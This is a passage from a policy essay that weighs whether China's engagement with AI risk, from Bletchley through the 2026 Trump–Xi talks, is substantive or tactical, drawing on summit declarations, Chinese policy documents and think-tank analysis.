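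Drexel was less hopeful. He said American diplomats often complained that when they approached climate change or biological risks as shared problems, China treated them as secondary to its wider contest with the United States. These complaints are a better reason to doubt China's commitment than anything that happened at Bletchley because they concern repeated dealings over many years, though they come from only one side.

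The summit also led to some new institutions. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, was to chair a report on the state of the science, and the UK government opened its advisory panel to representatives of every attending country. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a well-connected group of Chinese experts developed a body in China after the summit that could talk to foreign governments about frontier risks. These arrangements make further talks easier, but they don't give either side a way to inspect the other's laboratories.

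### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

China took part in the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, according to the participant list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In October 2024, another Carnegie Endowment paper called Britain's original invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct".

At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that more than 60 governments, including China's, had signed, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, who was far senior to Wu. JD Vance, who as a senator in 2023 had sympathised with those urging caution, was now the US vice president and used the summit to attack "excessive regulation" by the European Union.

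| Summit | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Signed | Refused | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

Britain's stated reason was quite different from Vance's complaint. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, thought that refusing to sign would damage the credibility Britain had earned on AI safety. But if Britain's explanation was sincere, it refused because the statement was too weak, and signing a vague text does not necessarily show more willingness to accept limits than rejecting it.

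All three countries endorsed the declaration from the February 2026 New Delhi summit, which set out principles such as wider access to AI and trustworthy systems. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations as endorsers, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) later counted 89 countries and the European Union. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments, so the United States and China again had no commitments to verify.

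## Was Beijing's engagement with AI risk substantive or tactical?

By signing the Bletchley Declaration, China agreed that advanced AI could be dangerous but accepted no limits on its own AI. President Xi Jinping also launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in November he and President Joe Biden agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Western analysts disagreed about whether Beijing feared the dangers it described or was using them to win concessions.

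The question matters for premise 5 because, without inspections of Chinese laboratories, the United States had to judge whether Beijing had its own reasons to keep a promise. Inspections would have made Beijing's motives much less important.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) gives the full text, which has eleven paragraphs of proposals. The dispute over Beijing's motives turns on these passages:

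| Subject | What the Initiative asks for |
|---|---|
| Human control | Developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and make it more explainable and predictable |
| Testing | A system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk |
| Misuse | Joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals |
| Military AI | A "prudent and responsible attitude", especially from major countries |
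| Technology restrictions | No disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" |
| Alliances | No "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI |
| Developing countries | Equal rights to develop AI, a greater say in governing it, and open-source technology |
| Institutions | Discussions at the United Nations about an international body to govern AI |

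The passage on technology restrictions plainly refers to American export controls, which Washington had tightened the day before. Chinese officials must have written most of the text before that, but the original controls were already a year old.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative sets no thresholds, deadlines or penalties, so a government could endorse it without changing any policy. Two of its aims also conflict, because countries can't easily keep AI out of terrorists' hands while sharing it on open-source terms.

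Chinese officials promoted the text abroad and planned to use it at home. China's UN mission sent it to the secretary-general with its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). In early November, Gao Lin of China's internet regulator, the CAC, proposed using it as a framework for writing Chinese technical standards, according to SESEC, a European office that follows standards in China. He also wanted colleagues to publicise it at major events.

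### What Biden and Xi agreed

Xi met Biden near San Francisco on 15 November. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) contains one sentence on AI, in which the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve safety through government talks.

*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), the account published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirms the talks but doesn't mention AI risk or safety. Washington announced them as talks about safety, whereas the Chinese account lists AI with trade, agriculture and climate change as an area of common interest. It also reports that Xi complained at the meeting that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests", and that he asked for the sanctions to be removed.

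Neither account mentions a ban on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, although news reports before the meeting had predicted one. The prediction came from the *South China Morning Post*, where Patrick, Magnier and Wang, in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, cited two unnamed sources who said the presidents would also ban AI in the control of nuclear warheads. American outlets, including Fox News, repeated it. Bishop (2023), in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, wrote that he "would be shocked if they go so far as a pledge".

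Bishop was right. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) noted that neither Biden's remarks nor the White House readout expressly linked AI to nuclear weapons. The United States had struggled to get even friendly governments to agree on the subject. In February 2023 it published a political declaration on military AI that included a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but it later removed the promise to avoid deterring other countries from endorsing the declaration. Biden and Xi made a statement on AI and nuclear weapons a year after their 2023 talks, in November 2024, so the commitment is easy to misdate.

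### Evidence that the concern was real

Chinese scientists had been warning about advanced AI for some time, as Sheehan (2024) recounts in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. Wen Gao, who directs a major Chinese laboratory, co-wrote a 2021 paper arguing that if AI improved itself until it far surpassed humans, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. Gao is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership.

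In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Initiative uses almost the same words, so Beijing did not invent the phrase for a diplomatic occasion or in response to the export controls, which came a year after the norms.

In 2023 there were more signs of concern:

- In April the Politburo called for the development of general AI and, in the same sentence, for attention to preventing its risks.
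- In June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence hosted a full day of discussions on frontier safety between Chinese and Western scientists.
- In October Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, put his name to a paper warning that uncontrolled AI could lead to human extinction. Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms, was another of its authors.

In August 2023 a group of scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law, which they had no power to enact. It would have required companies to get a permit to develop or offer any AI on a "negative list" of higher-risk AI. The model law went further than the Interim Measures, which exempt research, and was much closer to the licensing that Sam Altman had proposed in Washington.

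The consultancy Concordia AI collected much of this evidence in its October 2023 report, *State of AI Safety in China*, which covered technical research, government policy, company practice, expert opinion and public attitudes. Concordia AI promotes international cooperation on AI safety, so it had a reason to emphasise Chinese concern, but it also reported that leading Chinese laboratories had been largely passive about governing their own frontier risks.

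This is good evidence of what Chinese scientists thought. Sheehan argues that it is also some evidence of the government's thinking, because academics in China fill official advisory bodies and often have more influence on policy than their American counterparts. But even influential advisers don't always persuade the government, and Sheehan himself wrote that after Bletchley it was still unclear whether Beijing's actions reflected "genuine concern or simply geopolitical maneuvering".

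### Evidence of tactics

On the tactical reading, Beijing talked about AI risk for other purposes. Its proponents suggested three.

One aim was relief from export controls. According to Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks*, Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, said Beijing wanted a working group on AI "to complain about tech controls". The complaints in the Initiative and in the Chinese account of the San Francisco meeting support his claim.

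Beijing also sought influence in the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative to an audience from many of these countries and offered them technology and a greater say in how AI is governed. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that on military AI, China's diplomacy was "still focused on rivaling and counterbalancing US efforts" to set standards. China had not endorsed the American declaration on military AI, which 45 other countries had joined the United States in endorsing. It also abstained when the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 5 to study autonomous weapons. China supported a ban on such weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover only systems nobody could supervise or switch off.

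The last was time to catch up. This has the least support in the texts, since neither asks the United States to slow down. It rests on China's ambitions, which William Hannas described to a House subcommittee on 20 September 2023. In his *Testimony before the House Committee on the Judiciary* (Hannas, 2023), he said that China wanted a "first mover advantage" in general AI and was taking at least three routes to it:

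1. Large models trained on a lot of data with a lot of compute.
2. AI based on mathematical descriptions of how the brain works, the subject of some 30 Chinese laboratories and centres.
3. Direct links between human brains and computers.

One institute in Beijing planned a staff of 1,000, and its director compared the effort to China's development of nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites. Hannas also quoted Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who represented China at Bletchley six weeks later, as hoping to combine human brains with machine intelligence.

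Hannas's testimony showed that China was serious about building general AI, but a government can pursue a technology while fearing it, as OpenAI's leaders did in 2023. The testimony is therefore a reason to doubt that China would be willing to stop building it, but not to doubt China's interest in safety tests or in keeping AI under control.

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security were more worried about accidents. Their 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe", begins with Chernobyl. The worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War came from a badly designed power station and "authoritarian crisis bungling", while the superpowers worried about each other's weapons.

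Drexel and Kelley explained their reasoning that summer in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. Kelley said that about four in five Chinese people were more optimistic than worried about AI, against 35 per cent of Americans. She attributed this to a loose safety culture, a willingness to take risks Americans would not, and a state that hid its disasters so that nobody learned from them. The authorities had harassed or detained people who raised the alarm about Covid-19 and SARS. Kelley said Beijing's support for international standards raised the question "Is it all for show?"

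Her question came before the Initiative and the San Francisco meeting. Her evidence is also a better guide to what Chinese officials would do after an accident than to whether they would try to prevent one. A party that fears embarrassment has equally strong reasons to want safe AI and to conceal failures. Drexel and Kelley wanted democracies to set international standards. Drexel doubted that China would follow them without solid verification, so he also proposed monitoring Chinese laboratories and limiting their access to chips. None of these proposals required the West to leave its own AI unregulated, so their distrust of Beijing did not lead them to the race argument.

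### How *anquan* feeds the disagreement

Analysts could read the same Chinese sentence in different ways because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". For years, Party leaders had called for AI to be *anquan*, reliable, and controllable. A Western safety researcher might take this to mean that AI should not escape human control, but Sheehan thought the context pointed to national security and China's control over its own technology. The word can also refer to protecting a model from hackers or keeping forbidden political content out of its answers.

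The Initiative's official English version uses the word "secure", while the White House said the planned talks were about "safety". Each side could enter the talks believing that the other had agreed to discuss its subject.

The meaning is sometimes clear from context. The Initiative's line about human control is addressed to organisations doing research and development and appears beside a call for explainable and predictable AI, which fits a technical meaning better than a political one. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan noted that the call came in a section on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, and that the document covered AI-generated content elsewhere. He concluded that the party meant large threats to the public, not censorship.

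Commentary on the plenum was inconsistent. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in the party's newspaper called for "frontier safety technology". Because of this ambiguity, a hopeful reader can mistake a demand for political control for concern about catastrophe, and a suspicious reader can dismiss a real warning as censorship.

### Different people, different motives

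A third reading is that Chinese scientists, ministries and leaders had different motives. *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) notes that the CAC was the lead author of the Initiative, while the science ministry led the delegation to Bletchley. The CAC is responsible for online information, which may explain why the Initiative objects to using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries. The science ministry's advisers had written about keeping AI under human control. An American official could hear quite different concerns depending on which agency sent the delegation.

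One person can also have mixed motives. In a June article in Global Times (2026), a party newspaper, a scholar at a state think tank warned of AI's "Chernobyl moment". He wanted outside safety evaluations, compulsory filing for important models, and stricter thresholds for any that could help with biological weapons. He also warned that safety governance would become a new technical barrier without wide international participation, and he might have been sincere about both concerns.

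*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Chinese leaders' priorities shift between control and growth, depending on how they view the country's technological and economic position. This would explain why the CAC softened its generative AI rules in the summer of 2023, when Chinese companies were behind and the economy was weak.

The view that Beijing had mixed motives is the most realistic but also the hardest to disprove, because almost any behaviour fits some mixture. It is useful only if it yields predictions about who will act and when.

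### What each reading predicts

| Test | If the concern was real | If it was tactical | If motives were mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | Beijing gives up something valuable, such as secrecy or a capability | It signs only what costs nothing, and loses interest if it gets no concessions | It accepts small costs when a danger also threatens the party |
| Domestic rules | Binding tests for weapons-related abilities and loss of control | Binding rules on content, with only voluntary documents on frontier risks | Binding rules come slowly, and loosen when leaders fear falling behind |
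| Safety spending | It rises in both state laboratories and companies | It goes mainly to bodies that foreigners see | Universities and state laboratories spend more before companies do |
| No diplomatic gain | Precautions continue | Precautions lapse | Some agencies continue and others don't |

### Costs and concessions

The government talks that Biden and Xi had promised took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side. The governments issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office. Bishop's prediction about complaints came true, although the Americans complained too.

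On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met again, in Lima, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear weapon use*. The agreement was a statement of principle with no means of enforcement, and neither government gave up anything it was known to want. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the agreement did not arise from any fear that either country was about to hand control of these weapons to AI.

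The Lima statement was still more specific than anything in the Initiative, and China had its own reason to mean it. In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick (2024) found that Chinese defence experts worried that AI would make it harder for Beijing to control military crises. A state could want to prevent AI from starting a nuclear war on its behalf purely out of self-interest.

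Talks resumed under President Donald Trump. Singer (2026) argued in May that 2026 was "a much better time than 2024" for AI diplomacy. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing that month, their governments agreed to a new dialogue on AI. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) advised American officials not to trade looser chip controls for promises on safety, and to walk away if China wanted only looser controls. Sheehan thought the two countries probably could not reach binding agreements and suggested that each make its own AI safer while sharing some testing methods. This would not require trust, because each country would be acting in its own interest.

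The race argument came up again before the September talks, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quoted him and recommended asking the Chinese directly whether they would consider slowing down. It also described a Chinese state television post that seemed to set out Beijing's conditions for talks: the two sides should distinguish real security threats from mere competition, and any American rules should apply equally to American companies. The first condition could be a serious attempt to define the danger or a way to get chip controls onto the agenda.

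The rest of the year went like this:

| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in New York | Reuters |
| 26 September | After a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents | Wu |
| 10 November | Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing models before release | *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* |
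| 19 November | In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, and Trump opposed global rules | EconoTimes |
| 20 November | Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | AsiaOne |

The White House calls the new talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although the name suggests a focus on AI far beyond human ability. Officials have thus introduced a second ambiguous term, alongside *anquan*.

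These events count against the simplest version of the tactical reading, in which Beijing wanted only relief from export controls. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the dispute over chips was still unresolved, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) mentioned new American curbs on AI chips. China kept talking about AI anyway. But it was also getting a trade truce and presidential visits, so these talks don't test how it would act without any diplomatic gain.

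The incident channel is the first of these commitments that could put Beijing at a disadvantage. To use it, Chinese officials would have to tell a rival about a serious failure in a Chinese laboratory, perhaps before telling their own public. Given the record of concealment that Kelley described, a prompt warning would be strong evidence that Beijing's engagement was substantive. A warning from Washington would be just as revealing, since an American company might be equally unwilling to have its accidents reported to China.

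In Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination on safety and Trump refused global rules, which also reversed the two countries' roles in the race argument. Xi may have known that Trump would refuse, in which case he risked nothing by making the offer. Washington could have found out whether he was serious by accepting the offer and asking for inspections.

### Dangerous capabilities at home

Domestic policy is a better test of Beijing's sincerity than diplomacy, because Beijing gains less abroad from a rule that affects only Chinese companies. The Third Plenum's call for oversight was a promising sign, since the document was a guide for Chinese officials. Sheehan wrote in August 2024 that there was "mounting evidence" that China shared Western concerns about extreme risks. He proposed watching whether regulators made developers test for such risks and whether China created a counterpart to the British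 and American AI safety institutes.

China got its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in 2025. Chinese experts had developed it after Bletchley to talk to foreign governments. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that also advises the Chinese government, rather than a new agency to govern AI. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan are among its leading figures. Their presence is consistent with substantive engagement, but a body designed to deal with foreigners would also be expected if the engagement were tactical. The association's exact relationship with the government is unclear.

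Several Chinese documents now deal with frontier risks in detail. In July 2025 Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a voluntary framework for managing them. It sets "red lines" that AI should not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, and it covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. That September a revised framework from the national cybersecurity standards committee, also voluntary, warned about loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

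In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Like the Initiative, the plan combined work on safety with open-source technology and help for developing countries. The organisation launched in 2026, and Xi repeated at the launch that AI must always remain under human control. The prediction that Beijing would use AI governance to build influence in the global South has therefore held, but this doesn't show that its concern about AI risk was insincere.

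The prediction that China would introduce binding tests for dangerous capabilities has not yet clearly come true. China has no national AI law, so the permits in the scholars' 2023 draft remain a proposal. The *Global Times* author was still asking for stricter thresholds on biological weapons in June 2026, which suggests he thought such thresholds were inadequate or absent. Sheehan reported "emerging safeguards" for AI agents in July, and the ethics reviews that regulators introduced in March could eventually cover dangerous research.

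If a binding rule is the test of sincerity, Washington has not passed it either. Its framework for early access to frontier models is officially voluntary, but few people would conclude from this that American officials are unconcerned about AI-assisted cyberattacks. Governments often fail to regulate dangers they believe in because they fear the cost or their ministries disagree. China's lack of a binding rule shows that concern about extreme risks has not outweighed other priorities, as the mixed reading predicts.

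### Research, money and company practice

The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI's latest annual report, cited in a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review. This supports the substantive reading, but papers are an imperfect measure of effort. If Chinese research on making AI more capable grew as fast, the share of research devoted to safety did not change.

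In a 2023 paper, Yao and his fellow signatories asked major companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Neither Beijing nor the main Chinese companies publish figures showing how close the companies are to that share, so the prediction about spending remains untested. Sheehan found in 2024 that university groups produced much of China's technical safety research and that leading Chinese companies published relatively little.

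The Chinese company Zhipu AI joined an international set of safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set that December. But in later US government tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model gave harmful answers 94 per cent of the time when testers used common techniques for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for similar American models. Chinese scientists' concern about AI risk had not carried over to this product, and regulators had evidently not made DeepSeek fix the problem before release.

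Open release makes such weaknesses more serious, because anyone who downloads a model can keep using it after its developer finds a fault. It also brings China customers and goodwill abroad. According to the Center for American Progress, some experts took Xi's 2026 remarks on control as a hint that Beijing might restrict open models for security reasons. An order to withhold a popular model would be much better evidence of real concern than another declaration, because a Chinese company would lose users and China would weaken an important part of its diplomacy.
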